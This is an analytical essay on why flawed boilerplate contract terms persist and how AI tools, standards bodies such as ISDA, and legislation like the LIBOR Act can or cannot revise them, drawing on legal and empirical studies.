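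Suppose a company buys parts under 5,000 supply contracts. After a product recall, it discovers that a clause limiting its suppliers' liability also limits what they owe for recalls, which its lawyers never intended. The clause is in 1,500 of the contracts, but nobody knows which ones. A person spending 20 minutes on each contract would need about ten months to read all 5,000.

An AI tool could search them in far less time. If it catches 95% of the faulty contracts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, it would list 1,600 contracts, including 175 false alarms. A person would then check each listed contract in five minutes. Once a lawyer has approved a replacement clause, the tool can fit it to each contract in seconds, compared with 13 minutes by hand.

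The suppliers still have to sign, because neither side can normally change a contract alone. They benefit from the mistake, and the amendment would expose them to recall costs. Suppose 60% sign anyway to keep the customer happy, and negotiating with each of the others takes two hours.

| Work | Hours by hand | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the faulty clause | 1,667 | 133 |
| Drafting the amendments | 325 | close to 0 |
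| Negotiating with reluctant suppliers | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| Total | 3,192 | 1,273 |

In this example, where all the numbers are invented, AI cuts the total work by 60% but barely reduces negotiation, which grows from 38% of the work to 90%. Negotiation drops slightly only because the tool missed 75 faulty contracts, so the drop isn't a real saving. Some suppliers will also refuse the changes or want a higher price in return.

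Consent would be much easier to get if the fault hurt both sides. If the old contracts allowed notices only by fax, most suppliers would sign an amendment at once. The company can also wait and put the new clause into each contract at renewal, when the supplier must still agree but is already negotiating. About a third of three-year contracts come up for renewal each year, and an AI playbook would make sure nobody copied the old clause by habit.

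The search may also go worse than in the example. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted errors in real contracts to create more than 7,500 altered versions, then asked four models whether each document contained a discrepancy. On contracts from company filings, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught over 90% of the altered ones, but fewer than half of the contracts it flagged had been altered. Its overall accuracy was about 48%, so it must have flagged nearly every contract, altered or not. A tool that flagged nearly all of the 5,000 supply contracts would save almost no reading.

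This task was harder than looking for one known clause, and the models were small ones from 2024 and 2025. Some of the problems they flagged in unaltered contracts may have been real, if Spellbook is right about how many filed contracts contain errors.

Finding a fault that nobody has described yet is more difficult. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) reports on a small model for Japanese law that scored 0.829 out of 1 at writing whole contracts from a list of agreed terms. When the model was given single clauses, drawn from the Japanese government's model contracts and the official commentary on them, and asked to advise the client on risks and revisions, it covered only 24% of the points on a checklist based on that commentary. Larger models may well do better, but this one was good at drafting agreed terms and poor at identifying why a client might want a different clause. A company has to identify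 such a reason before it can start a search.

### Who would use the cheaper tools

Cheap drafting doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to depart from the market term. Julian Nyarko, one of the two researchers who assembled the collection of a million filed contracts, says in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that models are now pretty good at writing agreements, which leaves the question of what kind of contract to ask for. Many drafters have no view on that, and others have one but expect trouble if they act on it. If an unfamiliar clause made the customer's lawyer demand a $1,000 discount, the business owner with the $800 improvement would keep the old clause even if drafting were free. Lawyers' incentives and the difficulty of moving first can also keep a bad term in place, and cheaper drafting does little to change either.

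The stronger party often has the clearest reason to tailor terms. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, notes that companies can have AI attack their own contracts the way a determined customer would, then close the gaps it finds. If bad consumer terms come partly from careless copying, some of that carelessness has probably helped customers, and careful AI review would remove it. Hoffman also considers the opposite outcome, in which companies retreat to vague standards such as "reasonable wear and tear" because AI is so good at attacking explicit rules. That would leave more to the company's judgment unless the customer went to court.

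Consumer clauses were also the worst in Narayanan and Singh's trial, where small models wrote problematic clauses 27% of the time for contracts with consumers, 22% for contracts between businesses and 19% for contracts with governments. The typical faults in consumer clauses were broad disclaimers, weak remedies and a right for the company to change the terms by itself. A business with this right can find a clause that favours its customers and replace it in every contract without asking them, so it avoids the obstacle that held up the company with 5,000 supply contracts. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) judged the terms of generative AI services themselves to be imbalanced and potentially unfair to consumers.

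The weaker party can use AI too, but may get more timid advice. *Artificial Incompetence?* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo advised tenants on 30 ordinary clauses of a commercial lease, scoring each from 0 (accept) to 100 (renegotiate). Only the client varied, between an individual, a small company, a large company and a nonprofit. Most scores were similar, but where they differed much, the individual's was usually lower. The small company's score was over 30 points higher than the individual's on one clause, and the individual's score was never ten or more points higher than the small company's. The evidence is limited to one old model and 30 clauses. Greater bargaining power might justify some of the gap for a large company, but it is harder to see why it would for a small company or a nonprofit.

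In *Pure Imagination*, Lingwall and Hyde (2025) consider what would happen if AI agents negotiated for both sides. Consumer contracts are usually contracts of adhesion, which the customer can only take or leave. Lingwall and Hyde describe "anti-adhesive" contracts, in which AI would negotiate separate terms with each customer about as cheaply as a company now issues one standard form. This is the most ambitious version of the cost argument, and it addresses consent directly, because the customer's agent could negotiate the terms. The deal could also be better for the two sides overall, since a customer who doesn't care about fast repairs could trade them for a lower price.

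Lingwall and Hyde also warn of manipulation, and of "meaning chaos" when nobody can be sure what the parties agreed to. They measure the problem by the gap between the parties' real intentions and the uncertainty of the facts and the law. Where both are large, they suggest that courts apply tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, instead of contract law. Terms written for each customer would also be harder to police. A company could learn which customers never object and give them the worst terms. An agency that found an unfair clause in one contract could no longer assume that everyone else had signed the same clause.

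## The view that shared standards are worth keeping and can be revised centrally

Many people already know what boilerplate means, and separate terms for every customer would also destroy this useful shared understanding. On the third view, it is worth keeping, and one body should correct the faults in shared terms for everyone.

Bonds show the advantages clearly because most bondholders took no part in writing the terms. Gelpern explains in *The importance of being standard* that standard terms reduce drafting and negotiation, so lawyers can spend their time on whatever is new in the deal. Traders can buy a bond they know is standard without researching its terms, which makes the bond easier to sell. In a dispute, judges generally presume that the parties used a standard term in the standard way.

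Lawyers get only some of these benefits when they copy old contracts by hand. Gelpern describes government bonds as a handful of negotiated terms mixed with pieces of industry models from different periods, with odd phrases that nobody can explain. A court interpreting such a phrase has to decide whether the drafter meant anything by it. Gelpern therefore wants wording that is more uniform and easier to change.

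### Learning and network benefits

Kahan and Klausner (1996), in *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, divide the value of a common term into two parts. Learning benefits come from the term's past use. Drafters can copy it easily, earlier users have found the mistakes, courts have ruled on it, and investors recognise it. Network benefits come from other parties using the term during the life of the contract. If many parties use it, courts will keep interpreting the term as business changes, lawyers will stay good at advising on it, and plenty of analysts will know how to price securities that contain it.

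Early users create learning benefits for later ones and get none in return. With network benefits, early and later users benefit each other, as with telephones, where each new subscriber makes everyone else's phone more useful.

Kahan and Klausner give the example of a company with several partly owned affiliates that must decide who may take a new business opportunity. The company could write its own rule into its charter, which might suit it better than the one the law supplies. But its own rule would cost more to draft and might contain a mistake, a court might not uphold it, and investors might misjudge its value.

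These benefits can keep an inferior term in use even when every user would prefer the alternative. In an invented example, 101 companies use an old clause when a better one becomes available. The new clause is worth $600 more to each company on its own merits. The old one has $200 of learning benefits because courts have already ruled on it. Either clause is worth another $10 to a company for each other company that uses it.

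| Other companies that switch | Value of keeping the old clause | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,200 | $600 |
| 20 | $1,000 | $800 |
| 30 | $900 | $900 |
| 60 | $600 | $1,200 |
| 100 | $200 | $1,600 |

A company that switches alone loses $600. Switching is better than staying only if more than 30 others also switch, but if everyone switches, each company ends up $400 better off than at the start. If a group of 32 switched together, the remaining companies would do better by following. But the 32 would be worse off than before until each had more than 60 fellow users, so they would want some assurance that the rest were coming. A trade association can provide it by naming one text and one date for the switch.

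The same arithmetic can justify leaving a term unchanged. If the new clause were worth only $100 more on its own merits and every company switched to it, each would end up with $1,100 instead of $1,200, because they would all lose the benefit of the court rulings on the old clause.

In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, Kahan and Klausner (1997) don't expect market forces to produce the right amount of standardisation. A term can outlive the conditions that made it sensible, a poor term can become standard from the start, and a term that suits most companies can spread to others that it doesn't suit. They also found signs of learning or network benefits in real bond covenants.

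Company charters may be too uniform. Some legal scholars had expected companies to tailor their charters to attract investors. Klausner (2006), in *The Contractarian Theory of Corporate Law*, reports that public companies instead adopt "plain vanilla" charters, which leave most questions to the default rules of state law. For example, the law on when managers may take business opportunities for themselves is fairly permissive. The legal scholar Robert Clark considered this reasonable for small, closely held companies but too loose for public ones, yet few public companies had adopted a stricter rule. Klausner suggests that the law offer a menu of terms instead of a single default. Each term could then attract its own users and court rulings.

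### How a central body can update contracts

According to Gelpern, most industry and statutory standards have three features. One body produces the shared terms. The contract is modular, so the parties can combine those terms with their own and choose between versions. The body also commits to revising the shared terms.

Contracts for derivatives, whose payments depend on something such as an interest rate or a share price, have all three. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) writes a master agreement that covered trades with a notional value of close to $500 trillion when Gelpern wrote in 2017. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, and it is usually far more than the money that changes hands. Two firms sign the master agreement once and put any changes in a separate schedule. Each later trade needs only a short confirmation with the financial terms.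 The confirmation incorporates the master agreement and ISDA's published definitions by reference, which means it adopts their terms by naming the documents instead of copying them out.

This makes it much harder to alter a standard clause by accident. It also makes deliberate changes easy to find, because they are all in the schedule or the confirmation.

ISDA can help firms change existing contracts through a protocol, a standard amendment that it posts on its website along with a list of the firms that have accepted it. Once two firms are on the list, the amendment applies to the contracts between them without negotiation. ISDA first used a protocol in 1998, during Europe's move to monetary union. Government bonds have nothing similar, so the model clauses published by the International Capital Market Association (ICMA) usually appear only in new bonds.

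### Replacing LIBOR

The largest test of this method was the end of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate. LIBOR was based on figures from a panel of banks and was supposed to reflect the interest that large banks paid on unsecured loans. Borrowers and lenders around the world used it to calculate payments. Contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once relied on it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks made few of the loans that LIBOR was meant to measure, and investigators found that some of the banks had manipulated the rate.

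Many contracts had no workable fallback rule for setting the interest rate if LIBOR disappeared. Some had no rule, while others required someone to ask banks for quotes or to keep using the last published LIBOR, which would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one.

US authorities convened the Alternative Reference Rates Committee (ARRC), a group of private firms, in November 2014. In June 2017 it chose a replacement for dollar LIBOR called the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which tracks the cost of overnight loans backed by US government debt. A month later the head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority announced that banks had agreed to support LIBOR only until the end of 2021. According to the ARRC's closing report (2023), most people in the market had not taken earlier warnings seriously. The Congressional Research Service's *The LIBOR Transition* (2022) reports that financial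 firms were still writing LIBOR into new contracts in 2021.

After five consultations, ISDA published two documents on 23 October 2020, both effective from 25 January 2021. A supplement added fallbacks to ISDA's standard definitions, so new contracts that incorporated the definitions included them automatically unless the parties excluded them. A protocol added the same fallbacks to old contracts between firms that had both accepted it.

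Acceptance was voluntary, though regulators around the world urged it, according to Chambers' *LIBOR Transition ISDA Prepares to Launch 2020 IBOR Fallbacks Protocol and Supplement* (2020). JD Supra's *Key Date Reminder*, published before the documents took effect, puts the number of adherents at over 4,800. On the day they took effect, the number was above 12,000, across nearly 80 jurisdictions, according to ISDA's *New IBOR Fallbacks Take Effect for Derivatives* (2021). ISDA's list of adherents (2020) had reached 16,336 by February 2025.

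A list saves more work as more firms join it. Twelve thousand firms can form almost 72 million pairs. Most of those pairs had never traded, but those that had could update their contracts without negotiating separately.

The amendment also gave neither side an obvious reason to refuse. After consulting the market, ISDA chose to replace dollar LIBOR with a version of SOFR plus an adjustment for the historical gap between the two rates. A bank that paid LIBOR on some contracts and received it on others probably had little to gain by holding out. The suppliers in the earlier recall example, by contrast, would have lost money by signing. ISDA's *Countdown to New Fallbacks* (2021) presents the fallbacks as a "one-size-fits-all safety net" for firms that hadn't managed to negotiate something better suited to them.

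### Why Congress still had to act

The protocol covered derivatives, but bonds and most loans had no equivalent. ARRC's *LIBOR Legacy Playbook* (2022) estimates that contracts worth $223 trillion used dollar LIBOR at the end of 2020. It also estimates that $74 trillion of these would still be running after June 2023, when banks were due to stop submitting dollar rates. Over 90% of the $74 trillion was in derivatives, and around $5 trillion was in cash products such as bonds, business loans and mortgages.

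Bonds were the hardest to fix, because those issued under US law typically can't be changed in this way unless every holder consents. An issuer could offer to swap old bonds for new ones, but some holders would probably keep the old ones. The Federal Farm Credit Banks Funding Corporation made such an offer in 2020 and exchanged $1.6 billion of debt, 83% of the amount covered by the offer. The ARRC counts that as a success, though the other 17% kept its old terms.

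The ARRC had recommended good replacement wording in its published clauses for several kinds of cash product. The consent rule seems to have been the main obstacle. Bonds issued under English and EU law generally don't need unanimous consent to change the benchmark rate, and the ARRC reports that issuers amended significantly more of them.

Several US states passed laws to supply a replacement rate for LIBOR, but each covered only contracts governed by that state's law. *The Need for Federal Legislation in the Transition Away from LIBOR*, by the securities industry trade association SIFMA, argued for a federal law, partly to avoid "years of paralyzing litigation". The federal Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act became law on 15 March 2022. The Act also amended the Trust Indenture Act, a federal bond law that no state could have changed.

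The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023) explains how Congress supplied a legal default rule for contracts whose own terms had failed. If a contract already named a specific replacement rate that didn't depend on LIBOR, the Act left it alone. If a contract had no fallback, or only one that relied on LIBOR or a poll of banks, the Act inserted a SOFR-based rate chosen by the Board. If a contract allowed a particular person to pick the replacement, that person could still do so, but the Board's rate applied if they made no choice in time. The Act also protected people who used the Board's rate from lawsuits over it. Parties could opt out in writing.

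Estimates of the amount at risk differ widely. The office of Congressman Brad Sherman warned in *Sherman Bill to Protect U.S. Financial System from $16 Trillion LIBOR Uncertainty* (2021) that parties would be unable to calculate the interest on $16 trillion of debt. In the ARRC's breakdown, cash products came to only about $5 trillion, and some of those had a workable fallback. If that breakdown is right, the $16 trillion must include many derivatives, most of which the protocol could fix.

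The banks stopped submitting dollar rates after 30 June 2023. The last temporary version of LIBOR, which its administrator calculated by formula for old contracts, appeared on 30 September 2024. The replacement of LIBOR is strong evidence that central bodies can repair a fault in a huge number of contracts. But it took about a decade, and the ARRC estimates that it required millions of hours of work and cost billions of dollars. Market participants also had a public deadline after which the old term would stop working. Most bad clauses have no such deadline, so a confidentiality agreement that covers only stamped papers will go on working just as badly every year.

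LIBOR was also hard to replace because so many people used it. The ARRC observes that few of them had asked whether the rate was sound enough for such heavy use. Gelpern recognises the wider risk that a court misreading a standard term can disturb a whole market at once.

### Changing the text that AI tools start from

AI drafting tools could bring some of ISDA's advantages to ordinary contracts. If a provider replaced the stamped-papers rule in its model confidentiality agreement, every user who then asked for an agreement without naming terms could get the broader clause. A standards body could do much the same by publishing a text for tools to retrieve. In the toy model, a steady minority of drafters halted a better term's decline, and users of a popular tool might form such a minority if they kept the new clause.

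Law Insider, a vendor of contract software, promotes a version of this idea under the name "AI-powered standardization". Its chief legal officer, Electra Japonas, argues that negotiations are slow because the parties have no shared idea of what is fair and usual, and that faster review doesn't give them one. When software flags a clause as non-standard, the lawyer still has to ask what it was compared with. Japonas points to oneNDA, a standard confidentiality agreement that companies developed together to avoid renegotiating the same terms in every deal. The proposed next step is software that also uses information about which terms the market currently accepts. Law Insider sells more than 50 ready-made AI playbooks, so it would benefit if companies adopted the idea.

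The two parts of the proposal could have opposite effects. The companies behind oneNDA decided what the agreement should contain and can revise it, while market data only shows what people have been signing. Japonas asks whether such data might be "simply an aggregation of historical biases". Software that treated the most common clause as the right one would strengthen the feedback loop.

AI drafting tools also differ from ISDA's system in practical ways. A new starting text doesn't change contracts already signed. A language model may also rephrase a standard clause each time, and a court may then question whether the new wording changes the meaning. To prevent this, the tool would have to insert the approved text word for word or incorporate it by reference. If the text is incorporated by reference, the contract should also specify which version applies, so that a later revision can't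 change the deal without the parties' consent. ISDA's supplement avoided this problem by applying only to trades made from its effective date.

### Who controls the default

A provider that can improve a clause for all its users can also change it to favour itself or its highest-paying customers. Users who rarely read the default clause may not notice.

Apple's default app licence shows how much power a private company can have over other people's contracts. The licence governs the relationship between an app's developer and its users. A developer can opt out but must still include certain terms that Apple requires. Nenadic argues that Apple may have more influence on the content of contracts than many formal legal rules do, and calls platforms of this kind "Platform Republics". But app developers can't vote out Apple the way citizens of a republic can vote out their lawmakers. The default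 may still be useful to a small developer who would otherwise have a worse licence or none. The app's users can't opt out, however, and must accept the licence or do without the app.

One alternative is for nonprofits to write the forms. Gelpern cites an article by the law professor Kevin Davis, *The Role of Nonprofits in the Production of Boilerplate* (2006), which analyses boilerplate as a public good and considers the case for trade groups and other nonprofits producing it. A clause is a public good because any number of firms can use it, and its author can't easily stop them from copying it. A law firm therefore has little reason to spend heavily on a clause that its competitors will get free. A trade association can share the cost among its members.

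Nonprofit status doesn't make a body neutral, though. ISDA began as a group of derivatives dealers. It has since admitted smaller funds and companies outside finance, but Gelpern notes that large financial institutions still dominate it. Thousands of people belong to its documentation committee, but only a small fraction are active. This may matter less among professional traders than it would elsewhere. For example, tenants would have good reason to read a landlords' association's standard lease carefully, even if the association were a nonprofit.

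Gelpern's proposal for government bonds would give outsiders a say in the standard terms. A drafting group with rotating members would publish its drafts, invite comments from the market and the public, and post those comments online. It would meet perhaps twice a year to consider revisions. Borrowers could depart from the standard, but only in a separate schedule visible to everyone. A revision accepted by a set majority of the affected bondholders could bind the rest, which would remove the obstacle that stopped American issuers from replacing LIBOR.

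Gelpern expects the politics to be difficult. Governments and investors would argue over seats in the group. If the group required consensus, a country could block a standard it disliked, and would have more reason to do so if investors were suspicious of departures from the standard. Lawyers who now write these contracts could lose fees and influence. Some borrowers may prefer the present muddle because it lets them change their terms without attracting attention.

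AI providers could adopt several of these safeguards at modest cost. They could publish their default clauses, announce changes and invite objections. They could also follow Klausner's suggestion and offer a menu of three clauses, one favouring the supplier, one favouring the customer and one in between. A general chatbot, though, may have no default clause to publish, because its wording can vary from one request to the next. Perhaps nobody at the company has ever considered whether that wording is any good. A firm that dislikes ISDA's definitions can look them up and complain to the people who wrote them. Chatbot users could do the same only if the provider first chose its default terms and wrote them down.

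## Why bad terms survive among well-advised parties

Lawyers may not use a better text even after it is published. In 2011 the American Bar Association published a model merger agreement that hundreds of lawyers had spent more than 15 years writing. Companies whose merger agreements are filed with the SEC can afford excellent lawyers, yet *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements* (Anderson and Manns 2016) found that only one of 12,407 such agreements filed between 1994 and 2014 was more than 50% similar to the model. Most of those agreements were older than the model, but the three years of deals after its publication could have produced more than one match.

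AI can help change a stuck term only if it weakens whatever keeps the term in place. Researchers have proposed several causes: the cost of drafting, network benefits, the short-term incentives of lawyers and bankers, the fear that a change will signal weakness, herding, and the habit of negotiating from earlier deals.

### What can be wrong with a term

The kind of fault also matters, because some faults have defenders. In *Contractual Landmines*, Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024) found 17 kinds of harmful wording in a random sample of government bonds, and many of these appeared in several contracts. They counted wording as harmful if someone had used it as leverage for a better price in a later debt negotiation. They call such wording a landmine because it can go unnoticed for years, until the borrower stops paying.

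Russia's bonds, for example, traded at or above face value before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and few people paid attention to their terms. When sanctions made a default look certain, people who read the contracts closely found more than half a dozen hidden dangers, some to the creditors and others to Russia itself.

Landmines get into contracts in different ways. Some are subversive accretions, which are apparently deliberate additions to familiar wording that help one side later, often by turning a clear rule into a vague standard. Suppose a bond requires payment within 30 days, and the government's lawyers add "or as soon as practicable". The new words look harmless, but they give the government an excuse to pay late. Other landmines are mistakes, such as an undefined key term or two conflicting clauses. Others are historic holdovers, which are terms carried over from another kind of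 deal. When lawyers drafted the modern government bond in the early 1990s, they borrowed terms from corporate bonds and older government debt, and some of those terms don't suit a modern state.

A term that once worked can also become bad without anyone editing it, because the law or the business around it has changed. In a Jotwell review of another article by the same three scholars, Hoffman lists this problem, obsolescence, alongside landmines, holdovers and accretions.

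AI should be most useful against mistakes, because the parties rarely have a reason to keep them. But if a tool flags an accretion, the side that added it will probably defend it, and could also use AI to write a subtler one.

### The cost of drafting

Anderson and Manns found that lawyers in large deals change much of the text they copy, which is evidence against the cost of drafting as the reason bad terms survive. They compared every pair of agreements in their collection, about 77 million pairs, by counting the words inserted or deleted to turn one agreement into the other. An agreement's closest earlier match was probably its precedent, the document its lawyers started from. The median agreement differed from its precedent by 21,866 insertions and deletions, in documents of about 27,000 words. Lawyers who already make that many changes could fix one more clause with little extra work.

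Many of the changes may be unnecessary. When the same acquirer made another deal, its new agreement was generally over 70% similar to the old one, compared with about 50% for agreements in general. Anderson and Manns infer that clients who buy companies repeatedly limit the rewriting, and that much of the rest is "editorial churning" that increases legal fees. The changes also build up, so that after ten rounds of copying, an agreement was hardly more similar to the original than to a randomly chosen agreement.

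Their method measures wording, though, so it can't show whether the edits were worthless or improved the terms. The other side's lawyers may have insisted on many of the edits. But a lawyer can also rewrite every sentence of a clause without fixing its fault, so heavily edited terms can still be sticky.

Part of the problem may be that lawyers choose poor precedents. Outside banking, only 28% of the precedents came from the same industry as the new deal. The acquirer's law firm had worked on the precedent deal in 59% of the cases for which Anderson and Manns report its role. They conclude that lawyers start from a familiar contract instead of looking for the most suitable one, partly because deals begin at short notice. AI could help by searching thousands of old agreements for a closer match in minutes. It could also check a contract when people don't have time to. Some of the 31 experts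 Scott and colleagues interviewed said the window for issuing a bond is too short to negotiate its wording.

### Network benefits and the need to move together

In the earlier example of 101 companies, a company that switched to a better clause alone would lose network benefits. These benefits are hard to measure in real contracts. Kahan and Klausner found signs of them in bond covenants (promises by the borrower), but lawyers who copied out of haste or caution would also have produced similar covenants.

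A better test is to follow one outdated clause through two markets. The No Recourse clause dates from the late 1800s and stops a company's creditors from pursuing its owners. American company law now gives owners much the same protection, but the clause has become important again in deals by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money. Court rulings, some from the 1990s, in effect limited the standard wording to claims for breach of contract. This left owners exposed to other claims, such as tort, unless their lawyers extended the clause to cover them.

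Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019), in *Revising Boilerplate*, checked whether lawyers did so in a random sample of more than 600 private equity contracts and public companies' bonds, dated from January 2005 to June 2019. They summarise the results in *Revising Boilerplate in Private Equity and Public Company Contracts* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. From 2012 onwards, lawyers revised the clause in over half of the private equity contracts, and in nearly all of those from the field's top five law firms. They revised it in few of the public companies' bonds. The study also looked at about 20 bonds from government-linked borrowers, too few to include in the sample, and found the clause's wording unchanged in all of them.

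The change began in 2012, and no new ruling explains the timing. That year, senior lawyers at a series of industry meetings urged their colleagues to fix the clause. One of them was Glenn West, a mergers lawyer who had co-written an article about the problem the year before. Choi and colleagues conclude that such events matter because they signal that other lawyers are likely to change their contracts too. They also conclude that large law firms speed up the shift.

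This supports the idea that lawyers were waiting for each other, but the two markets differ in other ways. A private equity firm risks its own money if the clause fails, while a public company's shareholders are scattered and each has little at stake, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the meetings from the effect of having more to lose. Even the faster market took years to respond to the rulings.

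### Lawyers and bankers who won't bear the cost

Choi and colleagues had expected the difference in stakes to matter. When a government issues a bond, its officials, the bankers and the lawyers on both sides want to finish the deal. A bad clause does harm only if the government defaults, and by then most of them will have left. The citizens and bondholders who bear the losses had no part in the drafting.

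Scott and colleagues add that the two sides' lawyers don't check each other as they would in an ordinary negotiation. The borrower's lawyers write most of the contract. The banks nominally represent the future bondholders but mainly want to sell the bonds, so an accretion that helps the borrower can enter the contract unchallenged.

The interviews provide only mixed support for this explanation. Some experts said that parties carefully negotiate changes to standard wording, while others said that nobody has time to. Some called the landmines inexplicable mistakes, while others thought the market worked well. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the answers did little to reveal a coherent, testable story.

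A lawyer can also have a personal reason to leave a clause alone. Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley's *Contractual Evolution* describes research suggesting that a lawyer who introduces a new clause, even a better one, risks being blamed if something goes wrong. A lawyer who copied the usual clause can point out that everyone else did the same.

But lawyers' incentives can produce too much change as well as too little. Lawyers who bill by the hour earn more from rewriting, and small alterations can make a firm look like a leader in its field. These incentives may explain why lawyers edit so much without fixing the faults, because the client sees the edits immediately and the faults harm someone else later.

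AI doesn't change who bears the loss from a bad term. It could make it harder for lawyers to plead ignorance, since a lawyer whose software had flagged a clause would have to explain why it stayed. But if the software had approved the clause as standard, the lawyer could use that approval as an excuse.

### Looking weak and following the herd

Some parties keep a term because they worry about what asking for a change would suggest. If a supplier asks for an unusual limit on its liability for defects, the customer may wonder what the supplier knows about its products. The supplier might therefore keep the usual clause even if the new one would suit both companies.

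Gelpern, Gulati and Zettelmeyer (2019), in *If Boilerplate Could Talk*, found this concern among governments. They interviewed more than 100 officials responsible for the bond contracts of 28 countries. The officials linked their reluctance to change non-financial terms to the need to follow a "market standard". What a standard term provided often seemed secondary to them. They appeared willing to give up some useful terms to avoid sending a bad signal and to keep their bonds easy to trade. Investors, too, focused on whether the form was standard and engaged little with its substance.

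These interviews are good evidence of what officials believe, but they don't show that investors would punish a change. Investors who pay little attention to a term might not notice a new version. The belief could still keep the term in place, because officials who expect punishment won't try changing it.

Herding is similar, except that the lawyer doesn't need to fear any particular reaction. West calls transactional lawyers "herd animals" who always see following the herd as safe. In his account, bad boilerplate usually began as a smart lawyer's solution to a real problem. Other lawyers copied it because it was good, and it then spread to deals where the problem didn't exist. Its origin makes it harder to challenge, because lawyers assume that so many able colleagues must have had a reason to use it.

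Herding and network benefits are difficult to tell apart, because both lead everyone to use the same clause. The difference matters for AI. If a shared clause is valuable because courts and investors know it, a lawyer who departs from it loses that value. But if lawyers use it only because it is safer to do what others do, they would lose nothing if they all dropped it together.

Buccola and Hoffman's *Precedent Terms* discusses at length Roberto Tallarita's research on companies about to sell shares to the public. Tallarita studied the terms that give founders' shares more votes than other shares. Companies with different needs chose similar terms at any given time, and then the whole market moved sharply to a new standard. Confusion, drafting costs and careless lawyers are poor explanations for this uniformity, because the terms are clear, easy to change and obviously important. Tallarita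 attributes the pattern to market norms.

AI could strengthen both the fear of departing from standard terms and the herding. A reviewer who might have skimmed past an unusual clause will now see it flagged, so a harmless departure is more likely to raise questions. Herding is also easier when software shows what other parties are doing.

### Bargaining from the last deal

Bad terms can survive hard negotiation too. In a leveraged loan, a bank arranges a large loan to a company with a weak credit rating, then sells pieces of it to investors. Buccola and Hoffman interviewed 20 professionals in this market, including investors, staff of a rating agency, and lawyers for borrowers and lenders. Borrowers and lenders typically negotiate about 100 terms, but most interviewees thought few of them affected the return investors demanded.

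One of these terms limits what a borrower can pay on later loans. Suppose the first lenders receive 3.5 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, and the limit is a quarter of a point. The borrower can offer new lenders up to 3.75 points above the benchmark. If it offers more, it must also raise the first lenders' rate. A looser limit makes it easier to take on new debt that competes with the first lenders' claim on the collateral. The investors care about this limit, which varies from deal to deal, but none of them can work out what another quarter of a point is worth. One chief investment officer with a background in applied mathematics tried to measure the value of such terms from past loans, but failed because the terms interact in too many ways.

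Since they can't put a price on the term, the two sides argue about what is normal. Interviewees generally treated the last three to five comparable deals as the precedent, and gave less weight to any that were more than a few months old. A party that has accepted a term in most of its recent deals has trouble refusing it in the next one. The two sides can also dispute which deals are comparable. One borrower's lawyer complained that banks had limited the relevant deals to companies that insure student debt, of which there were three in the world.

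Terms still change under this habit. A private equity firm with a deal that lenders badly want can win a new concession, and other borrowers then cite it. One lawyer recalled that "literally two weeks later" every deal on the market looked like the first. But the habit helps a bad term survive once it has spread, because a lender who objects has to justify departing from recent practice. Some lawyers for borrowers admit privately that the terms they obtain favour their clients too much.

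Buccola and Hoffman predict that "not much would change" if everyone in this market had a cheap database of every loan and as much computing power as they wanted. They reason that lawyers use past deals to argue about what is reasonable, and more data wouldn't settle the argument. They make an exception for AI that could price terms. A lender could then accept a looser limit in return for a higher interest rate, and would have less need to argue about precedent.

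The investor's failed attempt is weak evidence against that possibility, since more capable AI may handle the interactions better. The shortage of results may be harder to overcome. A model needs many past outcomes to estimate a small effect, as with the delivery clauses in Williams's proposal, and a loan term may matter only in the minority of cases where the borrower gets into trouble. Until AI can price these terms, a tool that reports the market term will mostly give each side more precedents to cite.

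### Terms that do change

Bad terms don't always survive. Jennejohn and colleagues divide earlier accounts of contract change into "too cold", where terms freeze, "too hot", where lawyers tinker needlessly, and "just right", where contracts adapt about as they should. They tracked several clauses through more than 2,000 merger agreements spanning two decades and found no single pattern. The spread of some clauses suggests that well-informed lawyers were fitting them to each client, but other clauses spread too indiscriminately for that explanation. Sometimes a shock disrupted an old practice and led to a burst of new drafting.

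One of the clauses they followed deals with pandemics. In November 2019 the French luxury group LVMH agreed to buy the jeweller Tiffany for $16.2 billion. The contract let LVMH withdraw if Tiffany's business suffered a serious setback, but not if a listed event, such as a natural disaster, had caused it. The list didn't mention pandemics. After Covid-19 closed Tiffany's shops, LVMH tried to withdraw, arguing that the omission was deliberate, and Tiffany sued. They settled on a price about half a billion dollars lower. Almost every merger agreement now mentions pandemics.

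Jennejohn and colleagues explain the different patterns with a mathematical model in which lawyers negotiate similar deals one after another. A new term suits some deals and not others, and each lawyer has only an imperfect signal of whether it suits the current one. Good terms spread quickly when the signal is accurate. Otherwise, lawyers have to learn from their own experience and that of colleagues they are connected to, which takes longer and leads to more mismatches between terms and deals. AI might speed up good changes by helping a lawyer judge whether a particular deal needs a term, rather than by reporting how many other deals contain it.

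West gives an example of slower repair. Many agreements for the sale of private companies limit the damages a buyer can claim if the seller's statements about the business are false. Some exclude any loss calculated as a multiple of earnings. Suppose a buyer pays $100 million, ten times the reported earnings of $10 million, and the true earnings are $9 million. The buyer has overpaid by $10 million, but under such a clause it might recover only the $1 million shortfall in earnings.

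West explained the problem in a 2008 article. By his own count, drafting had improved somewhat by 2014, but not enough, so he published a second article in 2015. Change then sped up, though he doesn't give his article all the credit. He says more people were talking about the problem. Well-known lawyers had begun to teach the point in mock negotiations, and a 2017 study found that powerful buyers were more likely to get the clause changed.

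West found that many of 58 agreements from early 2024 had no such clause, usually because the seller had no liability after the sale. Many others excluded only punitive damages, which rarely matter in these disputes. A few still had the old version, often with parts narrowed. West had campaigned for these changes and read the agreements himself, so he isn't a neutral judge. But the academic study he was replying to, by Choi, Gulati and their co-authors, also found that drafting improved for buyers after 2015.

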